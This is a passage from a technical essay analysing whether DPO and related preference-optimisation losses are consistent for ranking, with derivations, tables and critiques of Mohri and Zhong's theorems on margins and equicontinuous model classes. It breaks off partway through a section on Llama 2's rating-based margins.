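5. The bound now reads $1 \le \Gamma(\Phi(0) - \Phi(\varepsilon))$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the argument of $\Gamma$ goes to zero, so continuity gives $\Gamma(0) \ge 1$. Since $\Gamma$ never decreases, it is at least 1 everywhere.

For the logistic loss with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the zero function has a loss of 0.693, and no function in the class has a loss below 0.688. So the zero function's excess risk is at most 0.005, yet its ranking error is as high as possible.

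The way ties are scored matters little. If ties earn half credit, one can replace the zero function with a function that ranks $y$ first by a margin of less than $\varepsilon$, provided $H$ contains such a function. The new function's ranking error is 1 under either rule, and its excess logistic risk is at most $\Phi(-\varepsilon) - \Phi(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon$.

The choice of loss also matters little, because the proof assumes only that $\Phi$ is continuous and non-increasing near zero. The proof therefore covers the hinge loss and IPO's squared loss, which increases only for $u > 1$.

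### The 2023 result for ranking

The argument predates its application to DPO. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) showed in *$H$-Consistency Bounds for Pairwise Misranking Loss Surrogates* that most classes used in practice have no meaningful bound for ranking, where the model scores points in a space, such as images, instead of responses to a prompt. Their workshop paper, *Ranking with Abstention* (2023), gives essentially the same proof and shows which classes are equicontinuous.

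If a linear model's weights have norm at most $W$, its outputs at two points differ by at most $W$ times the distance between the points. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the factor is $\Lambda W$, where $\Lambda$ caps the output weights. A similar bound holds for any family of networks with a common Lipschitz constant, meaning a shared limit on how fast the output can change with the input. These fixed caps make each class equicontinuous. Without a cap, for any two distinct points and any amount, some linear model has outputs at those points that differ by that amount.

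The remedy proposed in 2023 lets the model abstain, for a penalty $c$, on pairs less than a distance $d_0$ apart. On the remaining pairs, the linear class has a reach of at least $W d_0$, which is enough for a useful bound. For the hinge loss, the excess error is at most the excess surrogate risk divided by $\min(W d_0, 1)$, apart from the minimizability gaps. With $W = 10$ and $d_0 = 0.05$, that bound is twice the excess surrogate risk.

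Mao and colleagues tested abstention with an image network trained on CIFAR-10 using the exponential loss. The network ranked pairs of images by class number and, without abstaining, got 8.33 per cent of them wrong. When it abstained on pairs closer than a threshold of 0.7, its average loss was 8.25 per cent with a penalty of 0.1 per abstention and 11.20 per cent with a penalty of 0.5. These figures imply that it abstained on about 7 per cent of pairs, and that it would have misranked about 11 per cent of those, compared with 8 per cent of the rest. Close pairs were therefore only somewhat harder to rank. At a threshold of 0.3, no pairs were close enough to abstain on.

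For language models, Mohri and Zhong define equicontinuity through scores, without a distance between responses. They explain it as the capacity of neural networks to give arbitrarily close scores to some inputs. That property is much weaker than their definition. Almost any network can give two responses nearly equal scores, but in an equicontinuous class, no network can give those two responses clearly different scores.

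### Two baselines for excess risk

Wills and colleagues call the same loss consistent because their bound, $\sqrt{2 \times \text{excess logistic risk}}$, compares a model with the best function of any kind. Mohri and Zhong compare it with the best function in $H$. On the single pair from the proof, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two baselines are far apart:

| | Compared with all functions | Compared with $H$ |
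|---|---|---|
| Lowest logistic loss | 0 | at least 0.688 |
| Excess logistic risk of the zero function | 0.693 | at most 0.005 |
| Excess ranking error of the zero function | 1 | 1 |
| $\sqrt{2 \times \text{excess logistic risk}}$ | 1.18 | at most 0.10 |

An unrestricted function can favor the preferred response by an ever larger margin, so its loss can approach zero. The zero function is a poor model by comparison, and the square-root bound holds but is uninformative here. The zero function is nearly optimal within $H$, however. Applying the square-root formula to its smaller excess loss, measured against the best function in $H$, would give an error bound of 0.10 for a model whose error is 1. The formula was not proved for that excess, so the two results do not contradict each other.

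The difference between the baselines is the approximation error of the class, which splits into two parts:

$$R_\Phi^*(H) - R_\Phi^*(\text{all}) = M_\Phi(H) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{s \in H} C_\Phi(s) - \inf_{u} C_\eta(u)\Big].$$

The first part is the minimizability gap. The second is the extra loss from the class's limited reach, which remains even if the best member of the class is chosen separately for each pair. An $H$-consistency bound includes only the first part. In the proof, the first part is zero and the second is at least 0.688.

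Putting the approximation error back gives a guarantee that holds for any class, including neural networks:

$$\text{excess ranking error} \le \sqrt{2\,\big(\text{excess logistic risk within } H + \text{approximation error of } H\big)}.$$

The excess ranking error here is relative to all functions, so whether the DPO loss counts as consistent for neural networks depends on whether the guarantee may include a term for what the network cannot represent. Mohri and Zhong's theorem shows that without this term there is no guarantee for equicontinuous classes. The drawback of including it is that nobody knows how large it is for a given language model.

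### A loss near zero still guarantees a low ranking error

The published abstract puts the result more strongly than the theorem does. According to Mohri and Zhong, minimising the surrogate loss "to zero can leave the true ranking error arbitrarily high". This is false for the logistic loss. Any comparison in the wrong order, or tied, has a loss of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, so

$$\text{ranking error} \le \frac{\text{logistic loss}}{0.693}.$$

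An average loss of 0.1 means that at most 14 per cent of comparisons are in the wrong order. This bound is the zero-margin case of an inequality that Mohri and Zhong use later in their paper. In their proof, the excess loss within the class goes to zero, but the loss itself stays at 0.693, its value at the start of DPO training, so a developer would be unlikely to mistake it for successful training.

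The summary for general readers contains a similar error. Mohri and Zhong write there that a model can appear perfect on the surrogate loss by making its score differences vanishingly small. In the proof, however, the differences are small for every model in the class, including the best one, and reducing a preferred response's score advantage does not lower any model's loss.

Even under the theorem, a training run that approaches the minimum loss on a fixed pair eventually corrects the order. The reach on that pair is positive, so the minimum is below 0.693, and any model with a loss below 0.693 ranks the pair correctly. Starting from the reference policy, the first gradient step that lowers the loss corrects the order. The proof uses a harder pair for each smaller excess risk. It therefore rules out a single bound for all distributions but does not determine how training behaves on any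 one of them.

### Can a class be both equicontinuous and scalable?

Suppose that $H$ contains every positive multiple of each of its scoring functions. If one function separates a pair by 0.001, a multiple of it separates the pair by 10. The reach on each pair is then either zero or infinite. Regularity rules out zero, so the reach is infinite and $H$ can't be equicontinuous.

Mohri and Zhong rely on this kind of scaling for two of their positive results. In one, which concerns the margin they add to the loss, they argue that a large language model can satisfy any fixed margin because its logits, the numbers that the softmax turns into probabilities, have no upper limit.

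The other is a consistency theorem for finite data. It assumes that the population contains finitely many pairs, that annotators are unanimous on each pair, and that some policy always gives the preferred response the higher logit. Multiplying that policy's logits by larger and larger constants makes every score difference grow without limit in favor of the preferred response, so the DPO loss goes to zero and the ranking error is zero. The same conclusion follows more directly from the bound that the ranking error is at most the loss divided by 0.693. With 20,000 equally common pairs, an average loss below about 0.000035 means that no pair is misranked.

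A training set with one label per pair often meets these conditions, so the result explains why a flexible model can fit its training labels. The result does not cover new pairs or a population in which annotators disagree.

The negative theorem has a further problem because language models have a finite vocabulary. If prompts and responses also have a maximum length, there are finitely many possible pairs, and one of them has the smallest reach. Equicontinuity requires that reach to be zero, which means that every function in $H$ ties the pair. But regularity requires some function to rank $y'$ strictly first, so no class meets both assumptions when there is a maximum length.

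A weaker version of the theorem still holds. If the smallest reach is $\kappa_{\min}$, the same proof shows that any bound valid for every distribution becomes vacuous once the excess logistic risk reaches about $\kappa_{\min}/2$. For a smallest reach of 0.01, this happens at an excess risk of about 0.005. Because the number of possible responses is so large, the smallest reach could be tiny for a class with capped weights, and the weaker version could then be almost as damaging as the original.

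### Which description fits a fine-tuned language model?

A reward model usually ends in a linear layer with no cap on its weights. Multiplying those weights by ten multiplies every score difference by ten, so the class of all such models is scalable. This argument does not apply directly to DPO, because a language model computes logits for tokens and not for whole responses. Multiplying the token logits by a constant does not multiply the score differences by the same constant, although the differences usually grow without limit as the constant increases. The architecture is therefore better described as placing no limit on score differences, but training can change this in several ways.

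Weight decay penalises large weights without setting a maximum. Its effect is often similar to a cap, and caps made the 2023 classes equicontinuous. Mohri and Zhong nevertheless suggest that weight decay can help consistency, because score differences near zero typically require weights near zero. This reasoning doesn't carry over to DPO, where differences near zero only require the policy to stay near the reference. With a low-rank adapter, however, weight decay shrinks the update and so pulls the policy towards the reference.

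**Low-rank adaptation** does not by itself limit the maximum score difference, although the same paper says it does. The rank restricts the directions in which the weights can change but not the size of the change, since multiplying one of the two thin matrices by ten multiplies the whole update by ten. However, many language models normalise the last hidden vector before the output layer, so if fine-tuning leaves both the normalisation and the output layer frozen, no logit can exceed a fixed size. That caps the score difference for responses of limited length. The cap does not make the class equicontinuous, because a class whose score differences never exceed 50 might still reach 50 on every pair, however similar the two responses are.

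Early stopping comes closest to the theorem's setting. A short run at a low learning rate can only move the weights a limited distance. In the linear approximation used to analyse DPO near the reference policy, the score difference is at most $\beta$ times that distance times the size of the difference between the two responses' log-probability gradients, so it stays small when the gradients are nearly equal. The relevant class is then the set of policies that a short run can produce, and a policy that is nearly the best in this class may still be poor.

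Experiments must determine how often the gradients nearly coincide, because similarity of meaning predicts this poorly. A reward model processes a whole response and may give "large" and "big" almost the same internal representation. DPO scores a response by the probabilities of its tokens, and the output layer has separate weights for each token. A policy can therefore make "large" more likely and "big" less likely even though they mean the same thing.

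### When few pairs are nearly identical

The negative theorem requires a single bound to hold for every distribution, including one that consists entirely of the worst possible pair. Real preference datasets contain other pairs too. Suppose $H$ can produce any score difference between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$ on all but a share $p$ of pairs.

The exceptional pairs can add at most $p$ to the excess ranking error. For the others, write $\theta = |2\eta - 1|$ for the excess ranking error from getting a pair wrong. A wrong order or a tie means an expected logistic loss of at least $\log 2$, while the class could have used its best difference up to $\kappa$. The excess logistic risk on the pair is therefore at least

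$$\psi_\kappa(\theta) = \max_{0 \le u \le \kappa}\Big[\frac{\theta u}{2} - \log\cosh\frac{u}{2}\Big].$$

This function is convex, so Jensen's inequality turns it into a bound on the average:

$$R(s) - R^*(H) + M(H) \;\le\; p + \psi_\kappa^{-1}\big(R_\Phi(s) - R_\Phi^*(H) + M_\Phi(H)\big).$$

The table shows what the second term allows when the excess logistic risk within $H$ and its minimizability gap add up to 0.01.

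| Reach $\kappa$ on ordinary pairs | Excess ranking error allowed, before adding $p$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | no guarantee |

A reach of 1 gives the same figure as unlimited reach. If 2 per cent of pairs are nearly identical and the class can separate the others by 1, the bound allows a total excess ranking error of 0.16. The minimizability gap may well be the larger problem in practice, since it includes the errors that arise when one set of scores has to fit conflicting pairs.

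Misranking two nearly identical responses also does less harm if annotators are divided on them. If they split 52 to 48, misranking the pair adds only 0.04 to its excess error. The proof requires annotators to agree unanimously on which of two responses is better when the model can barely distinguish them. Such pairs do occur, as when two solutions to a mathematics problem differ in a single digit, or two pieces of medical advice differ in the word "not". A dataset built from small corrections to otherwise identical answers could contain many such pairs, so it would be the most natural place to look for the failure the theorem describes.

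### Evidence from similar responses

Mohri and Zhong used DPO to train a rank-16 adapter for Llama-3-8B on 100 synthetic pairs. The responses in each pair had the same meaning and differed by only a few characters. They report that DPO stalled, with a final loss of 0.170 and a typical score difference of about 1.7. The important result for the theorem is that the loss fell far below 0.693. A model class whose score differences on these pairs were limited to 0.01 could not have got below 0.688. The adapter could evidently separate nearly identical responses, and a loss of 0.170 means that it misranked at most 24 of the 100 pairs.

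Their results on UltraFeedback look more favourable to the theorem but are inconclusive. They split the test pairs at the median semantic distance between the two responses. The DPO model correctly ranked 76.6 per cent of the more distinct pairs, 71.6 per cent of the more similar ones, and only 59.0 per cent of the most ambiguous fifth. Limited reach would produce this pattern, but so would labels that are less reliable when the responses are alike.

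The loss on the training pairs would better distinguish the two explanations. If a limited policy class were the cause, the DPO loss on similar pairs would stay near 0.693, because no policy in the class could push it much lower. If the labels were the cause, a flexible model could still lower the training loss by memorising them, and the errors would appear only on new pairs. The test with 100 synthetic pairs, where the training loss fell to 0.170, fits the label explanation better.

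## What does a fixed margin change?

Mohri and Zhong propose a margin to fix the inconsistency they prove, and conclude that it is both necessary and sufficient for $H$-consistency. Their paper uses "margin" for two different things. A hard margin limits the model class to functions that separate every pair of responses by at least $\gamma$. A margin-shifted loss keeps the same model class but replaces $\Phi(wu)$ with $\Phi(wu - \gamma)$, so $wu$ must be larger by $\gamma$ to give the same loss. The hard margin has a strong guarantee, but language models cannot meet its conditions. Practical methods such as SimPO shift the loss instead, which has a much weaker guarantee.

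### A hard margin on the model class

Under a hard margin, every function in $H$ must satisfy $|u| \ge \gamma$ on every pair, and for each pair the class must contain functions that give exactly $\gamma$ and $-\gamma$. For any convex, non-increasing loss, Mohri and Zhong then prove

$$R(s) - R^*(H) + M(H) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\Phi(-\gamma) - \Phi(\gamma)}\,\big(R_\Phi(s) - R_\Phi^*(H) + M_\Phi(H)\big).$$

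For the logistic loss, $\Phi(-\gamma) - \Phi(\gamma) = \gamma$, so the coefficient is $1/\gamma$. Mohri and Zhong write it as $1/(\beta\gamma)$ because they keep $\beta$ inside the loss and measure the margin in log-ratios.

The coefficient comes from comparing expected losses on a pair for which most annotators prefer $y$. A function that orders the pair wrongly has $u \le -\gamma$, so its expected loss is at least the expected loss at $-\gamma$. The class also contains a function with $u = \gamma$, whose expected loss is lower than that at $-\gamma$ by $(2\eta-1)\big(\Phi(-\gamma)-\Phi(\gamma)\big)$. Since $2\eta - 1$ is the excess ranking error on the pair, dividing by $\Phi(-\gamma)-\Phi(\gamma)$ gives the bound.

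With $\gamma = 1$ and no minimizability gaps, an excess logistic risk of 0.01 permits an excess ranking error of 0.01, compared with 0.14 under the square-root bound. The square root came from near-ties, and a hard margin keeps every function away from zero, so even on a pair with a 51 per cent preference, choosing $-1$ over $+1$ adds 0.02 to the expected loss. However, the model can no longer express a weak preference. With $\gamma = 1$, it assigns a probability of at least 73 per cent to whichever response it ranks first.

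A model whose scores vary continuously over a connected space of prompts cannot satisfy the hard margin if it ranks A above B for one prompt and B above A for another. The score difference would have to go from at least $\gamma$ to at most $-\gamma$ between the two prompts, so by the intermediate value theorem it would equal zero somewhere, which the margin forbids. Mohri and Zhong accept that their bound therefore applies only to models that rank the responses the same way for every prompt, or to models whose scores can jump, such as decision trees.

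Text prompts are discrete, so the difference between two responses' scores could in principle change sign from one prompt to the next without passing through zero. The number of possible responses is a more serious obstacle. If any two scores for a prompt must differ by at least $\gamma$, then the scores of $n$ responses must span at least $(n-1)\gamma$. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token responses, so with $\gamma = 1$ their scores would have to span about 10 billion. Developers also can't get a hard margin by adding a convex penalty on small score differences because, as Mohri and Zhong point out, the penalty would have to be highest at zero, and a convex function can't decrease in both directions from a point.

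### The bound for the shifted loss

For the shifted loss $\Phi_\gamma(u) = \Phi(u - \gamma)$, Mohri and Zhong prove

$$R(s) - R^*(H) + M(H) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\Phi(-\gamma)}\,\big(R_{\Phi_\gamma}(s) - R_{\Phi_\gamma}^*(H) + M_{\Phi_\gamma}(H)\big) + A_\gamma(H).$$

The last term is the margin approximation gap,

$$A_\gamma(H) = \frac{1}{\Phi(-\gamma)}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{s \in H} C_{\Phi_\gamma}(s)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{s \in H} C(s)\Big],$$

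where $C(s)$ is the expected ranking error of $s$ on a pair. The gap compares the best shifted loss that the class can reach on each pair, suitably scaled, with the best ranking error it can reach there.

At $\gamma = 1$ the coefficient for the logistic loss is $1/1.313 = 0.76$, which looks better than the hard-margin coefficient of 1. But most of the content is in the gap. A comparison in the wrong order has a shifted loss of at least $\Phi(-\gamma)$, so

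$$\text{ranking error} \;\le\; \frac{\text{shifted loss}}{\Phi(-\gamma)}.$$

The theorem reduces to this inequality, because the best attainable losses cancel when the definition of $A_\gamma(H)$ is substituted into the longer bound. The inequality also holds at $\gamma = 0$, where it becomes the earlier bound that the ranking error is at most the logistic loss divided by 0.693. The theorem therefore does not show that a shifted loss has a guarantee the ordinary DPO loss lacks.

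The gap is positive when the class cannot separate pairs by enough or when annotators disagree. Mohri and Zhong show that it vanishes if the class can scale its scores up without limit and some function in the class orders every comparison correctly. The second condition requires unanimous annotators. On a pair with a 60 per cent preference, the gap at $\gamma = 1$ is 0.56 even if the model can produce any score difference. The worst possible excess ranking error on that pair is only 0.20, so the bound does not rule out any possible error. On a 90 per cent pair, the gap is 0.29, which is below the worst possible excess of 0.80.

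For freely judged pairs, the formula of Bartlett and colleagues gives a better bound with no gap term. When $\theta$ is small, an excess ranking error of $\theta$ requires an excess shifted logistic risk of about $e^\gamma\theta^2/2$, compared with $\theta^2/2$ without the shift. With $\gamma = 1$, an excess risk of 0.01 limits the excess ranking error to 0.086 instead of 0.14. Some of this improvement is due only to scale, because the shifted loss is larger (1.31 instead of 0.69 on a tied pair).

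### Is a margin necessary and sufficient?

Mohri and Zhong's negative theorem shows that subtracting a margin inside the loss is not sufficient for consistency. The proof applies to any continuous, non-increasing loss, and such a loss remains continuous and non-increasing when shifted. It uses a single pair that no function in the class can separate by more than $\varepsilon$. With a margin of $\gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, the zero function has an excess shifted logistic risk of at most 0.0073 but a ranking error of 1.

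The bound for the shifted loss survives this example because the gap absorbs it. On the single pair,

$$A_\gamma(H) \;\ge\; \frac{\Phi(\varepsilon - \gamma)}{\Phi(-\gamma)} = \frac{1.306}{1.313} = 0.994.$$

The bound allows an excess ranking error of up to 0.994 even for a model with the lowest possible shifted loss in the class. This limit is 0.993 with no margin and 0.998 with a margin of 5, so raising the margin makes the bound slightly less informative. The inequality behind these figures appears in the paper as a result about classes with bounded scores.

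The hard margin is sufficient for a useful bound, but it achieves this by changing the function class. The new class excludes the zero function and can separate every pair by $\gamma$, which rules out the pairs that prevented a useful bound.

A useful bound needs neither kind of margin. The earlier bound based on a class's reach covers the ordinary logistic loss, even if the class contains functions that tie some pairs. The class must be able to separate the responses, but not every function in it has to do so, and the loss does not have to require a particular lead.

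### How the shift changes the minimiser

The shifted logistic loss still orders a pair correctly when each pair can be scored independently of the others. Its slope at zero is $-\sigma(\gamma)$, which is negative for every $\gamma$, so the loss remains classification-calibrated. When each response must have a single score, the loss still keeps a dominating response ahead because it remains convex, differentiable and decreasing.

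The size of the minimising score difference does change. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives

$$\eta\,\sigma(\gamma - u) = (1-\eta)\,\sigma(\gamma + u).$$

Write $\rho = \eta/(1-\eta)$ for the true odds. Rearranging gives a quadratic equation in $e^u$,

$$e^{2u} - e^\gamma(\rho - 1)\,e^u - \rho = 0,$$

whose positive solution is

$$e^u = \tfrac12\Big[e^\gamma(\rho-1) + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}(\rho-1)^2 + 4\rho}\Big].$$

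At $\gamma = 0$ this reduces to $e^u = \rho$, so $u$ is the usual log-odds. The table gives the minimiser for several margins, with the probability that the sigmoid assigns to it in brackets. The margins 0.3 and 1.6 are the smallest and largest of SimPO's tuned values.

| True preference | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 0.3$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 1.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 (60%) | 0.47 (62%) | 0.73 (68%) | 1.09 (75%) |
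| 75% | 1.10 (75%) | 1.27 (78%) | 1.78 (86%) | 2.32 (91%) |
| 90% | 2.20 (90%) | 2.45 (92%) | 3.10 (96%) | 3.69 (98%) |

A fixed margin makes every preference too strong. For near-ties, it multiplies the score difference by about $(1+e^\gamma)/2$, which is 1.86 at $\gamma = 1$, and for very strong preferences it adds about $\gamma$. Limited data and imperfect training do not cause this overconfidence, because the table describes exact minimisers for the whole population.

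Anyone who knows $\gamma$ can undo the distortion, because the minimiser rises strictly with $\eta$:

$$\eta = \frac{\sigma(\gamma+u)}{\sigma(\gamma+u)+\sigma(\gamma-u)}.$$

However, the policy itself stays distorted. If developers trained a DPO policy with this shift at $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the exact minimiser would multiply the reference policy's odds on the 60 per cent pair by about 1,500, compared with 58 without the shift.

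Even with the shift, the model separates a pair by $\gamma$ only if enough annotators prefer the same response. With $\gamma = 1$, the minimiser reaches a score difference of 1 only if at least 64 per cent agree, compared with 73 per cent without a shift. When 51 per cent agree, the shifted minimiser gives a score difference of only 0.07.

A fixed margin also doesn't fix the reversed order that single scores can cause. In the earlier 55-55-95 example, the logistic fit wrongly puts B ahead of A by 0.44. With $\gamma = 1$, the fitted scores are about $(1.42, 2.06, 0)$, so B's lead grows to 0.64.

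### Losses for which a margin is redundant

The exponential loss has no use for a margin, because

$$e^{-(u-\gamma)} = e^\gamma e^{-u}.$$

The shift multiplies the loss by a constant, which cancels in Mohri and Zhong's bound and leaves the minimiser at half the log-odds. In plain gradient descent, the constant has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

For the squared loss, the shift moves the target from 1 to $1+\gamma$, and the minimiser becomes $(1+\gamma)(2\eta-1)$. For the hinge loss, the minimiser moves from $\pm 1$ to $\pm(1+\gamma)$. In both cases, leaving out the margin and dividing $\beta$ by $1+\gamma$ would give the same lowest-loss policy. But for the logistic loss, the shift increases the minimiser proportionally more for weak preferences than for strong ones, so no single change of $\beta$ can reproduce its effect.

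### The margins in SLiC, IPO and SimPO

SLiC has a margin in its hinge. As Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, write the loss, it is

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y \mid x) + \log \pi(y' \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $y$ is the preferred response. Once $y$ leads by $\delta$, the ranking term contributes no gradient, although the supervised term continues to raise the probability of $y$.

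IPO's margin is the target of its squared loss. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) sets the target difference between the two log-ratios to $1/(2\beta)$, while *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) multiplies the difference by $\beta$ and sets the target to 1. These are the same loss with $\beta$ rescaled by a factor of two. The loss rises again when the difference exceeds the target, so the target also acts as a ceiling.

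Mohri and Zhong attribute IPO's robustness to this target, arguing that it enforces the separation that consistency requires. But the margin that minimises the expected loss equals the target only when annotators are unanimous. When 60 per cent of them prefer one response, that margin is a fifth of the target.

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) drops the reference policy and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. With $|y|$ for the number of tokens in $y$, the score difference is

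$$u = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y'|}\log\pi(y' \mid x),$$

and the loss is $-\log\sigma(u - \gamma)$ when $y$ is the preferred response. The sign of $u$ therefore shows which response the model finds likelier per token, whereas in DPO it shows only which response gained more relative to the reference policy. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

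Small margins in SimPO imply large differences in probability over a whole response. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1.6$, a preferred response that just meets the margin has an average log-probability per token 0.8 higher than the rejected response's. If both responses are 200 tokens long, the preferred one is about $10^{69}$ times as probable as the other.

Unlike IPO's target, this margin doesn't limit the lead. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the gradient and finds that the loss keeps increasing the lead on pairs that are already in the right order. This continues after the lead reaches the margin, although the paper describes it as stopping there. The weight on a comparison in the gradient is $\sigma(\gamma - u)$, which is still one half when the lead $u$ equals the margin $\gamma$. For a pair with a correct lead of 2, a margin of 1 raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.27. For a pair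 that trails by 3, it raises the weight only from 0.95 to 0.98. A margin thus shifts some of the training effort from misordered pairs to pairs that the model already orders correctly.

Meng and colleagues present the margin as part of the Bradley-Terry model, with $\sigma(u-\gamma)$ as the probability that the preferred response wins. They compare it to home advantage, a constant that sports statisticians add to the home team's strength. But home advantage favours the same team whoever wins, while SimPO subtracts $\gamma$ from the lead of whichever response won. If two responses have equal scores and $\gamma = 1$, the formula gives each a 27 per cent chance of winning, so the two chances add up to 54 per cent instead of 100. The SimPO loss is therefore not the negative log-likelihood of a preference model, which is why its minimiser overstates preferences.

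### Does the margin replace the reference policy?

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) derive SimPO's score from a version of RLHF that rewards the policy for high entropy instead of penalising its distance from a reference. The optimal policy is $\pi(y \mid x) \propto e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the entropy bonus, so the reward is $\alpha \log \pi(y \mid x)$ plus a constant that cancels within a pair. The derivation produces neither the margin nor the division by length, which Çağatan and Akgün treat as empirical additions. They interpret the margin as a fixed substitute for the reference policy's contribution to the DPO loss.

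That contribution is easy to see if one separates the terms of DPO's score difference:

$$u = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y' \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)}.$$

The second term acts as a margin that varies from pair to pair. Çağatan and Akgün recorded the reference policy's log-ratio between the preferred and rejected responses while training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO. The batch averages stayed in a fairly narrow range, which they consider consistent with a fixed margin. However, averaging over a batch hides much of the variation between pairs, which a fixed margin does not capture.

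The sign of the reference term also matters. The term acts as a positive margin only if the reference policy already favours the preferred response. Yang and colleagues stress that DPO's target is negative when the reference policy favours the rejected response. SimPO's target cannot be negative because its margin is positive.

DPO and SimPO also differ when annotators disagree. DPO's reference term changes sign when the label does, so it favours the same response under either label, and the minimising $u$ is still the log-odds. SimPO's margin counts against whichever response is labelled the winner, which inflates the minimising $u$. A fixed margin can therefore stand in for the reference policy on pairs that always receive the same label, but not on pairs where annotators disagree.

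### What happened when developers varied the margin

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B using SimPO, once with a tuned margin and once with $\gamma = 0$. In the Base setting, they started from a model fine-tuned on public demonstrations and trained it on the UltraFeedback comparisons. In the Instruct setting, they started from a released chat model, generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and had a reward model pick the best and worst. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers the model's answer to a baseline answer on 805 questions, with or without a correction for length. Arena-Hard does the same with 500 harder technical questions. All figures are win rates in per cent.

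| Setting | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Base | SimPO, $\gamma = 0$ | 16.8 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Base | SimPO, $\gamma = 1.6$ | 21.5 | 20.8 | 16.6 |
| Instruct | DPO | 26.8 | 24.9 | 16.3 |
| Instruct | SimPO, $\gamma = 0$ | 30.9 | 34.2 | 20.5 |
| Instruct | SimPO, $\gamma = 0.3$ | 32.1 | 34.8 | 21.0 |

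The margin accounts for 4.7 of SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO on the length-controlled measure in the Base setting, but only 1.2 of 5.3 points in the Instruct setting. With 805 questions, the sampling error of a raw win rate near 34 per cent is roughly 1.7 points, so the 1.2-point difference in the Instruct setting could easily be due to chance. Dividing by length mattered more than the margin, since SimPO without it fell below DPO on the length-controlled measure in both settings, to 11.9 and 19.1 per cent.

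Meng and colleagues also tried a range of margins in the Base setting. Reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response has the higher score, rose as $\gamma$ grew, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Larger margins also spread the score differences more widely and lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They suggest that large margins improve the fit to the reward but make the likelihoods less well calibrated, and they leave the question to future work.

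The theory of freely judged pairs does not explain the rise in reward accuracy, since the exact minimiser has the right order at every $\gamma$. More likely, the model was still far from the minimum. It passed over the data only once, and a larger margin increases the gradient on every comparison. If so, a higher learning rate or a different $\beta$ might also have raised accuracy. The main hyperparameter search covered only $\beta = 2.0$ and $\beta = 2.5$, so the ablation does not show whether SimPO without a margin could do as well at another $\beta$.

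The same experiments suggest that a margin is not necessary in practice. DPO, which has no margin, had a higher length-controlled win rate than SLiC and IPO, which both have one, in all four settings that Meng and colleagues tested (two with Mistral and two with Llama 3). Results on Arena-Hard were mixed. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of their margins.

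### Later comparisons

Later experiments mostly confirm SimPO's advantage over DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but not on Arena-Hard. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) reran both methods as baselines. In three sets of results on AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's length-controlled win rates were 54.3 per cent against DPO's 46.8, 29.3 against 22.5, and 70.9 against 67.8. On Arena-Hard, SimPO led in only one of the three, with 31.5 per cent against 32.7, 20.7 against 17.1, and 55.3 against 60.3.

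Mohri and Zhong measured ranking directly, using a SimPO baseline with $\beta = 1$ and a margin of 0.7 chosen on validation data. On UltraFeedback, averaged over five runs, SimPO beat the DPO accuracies given earlier by 1.4 points on the more distinct test pairs, 0.6 on the more similar ones and 6.0 on the most ambiguous fifth. With Qwen2.5-7B on another dataset, SimPO led by 1.3 points on distinct pairs and 0.6 on similar ones. These gains are modest except on the most ambiguous pairs, and the margin alone cannot be credited for them, because SimPO also removes the reference policy and divides by length. In the Qwen experiment, SimPO's score difference exceeded the target margin on 63 per cent of test pairs, against 58 per cent for DPO, which has no margin in its loss.

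The best margin varies widely between datasets and models. Meng and colleagues settled on 1.6 and 0.3 for Mistral's Base and Instruct settings, and on 1.0 and 1.4 for Llama 3's. *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that datasets with a small gap between preferred and rejected responses need a smaller margin, since a large one would no longer match the behaviour of the reference policy. That may explain some of the variation, but knowing how a dataset was built is not enough to predict its best margin. Both Instruct datasets were built the same way, with each model generating its own responses, but the best margin was 0.3 for Mistral and 1.4 for Llama 3.

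Çağatan and Akgün add that a large margin combined with a high learning rate can push the responses too far apart and worsen overoptimisation, in which the training objective keeps improving while output quality declines. They observed extreme drops in likelihood in their own runs and conclude that stability depends on the margin, the learning rate and the model's capacity together. Their experiments used small Pythia models on one summarisation task with a single random seed per setting, so the results support the claim that these settings interact more than they support any particular margin.

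## What do margins that vary between pairs change?

A fixed margin inflates every preference, but a response still ranks above any response it dominates. Developers have also used margins that vary between pairs, reasoning that two responses of very different quality should get very different scores. They have based these margins on annotators' ratings of preference strength, the gap between two reward scores, and the difference in meaning between the responses.

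If a freely judged pair has the same margin $m$ under both labels, the slope of the expected logistic loss at zero is $-(2\eta-1)\,\sigma(m)$, so the minimiser still has the right sign. If annotators' ratings set the margin, it can differ between those who prefer $y$ and those who prefer $y'$, and minimising the loss can then rank the wrong response first.

### Margins from annotators' ratings

Meta's report on its chat models, *Llama 2* (2023), describes the best-known version. Annotators chose the better of two responses and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure). The reward model's loss was

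$$-\log\sigma\big(u - m(r)\big),$$

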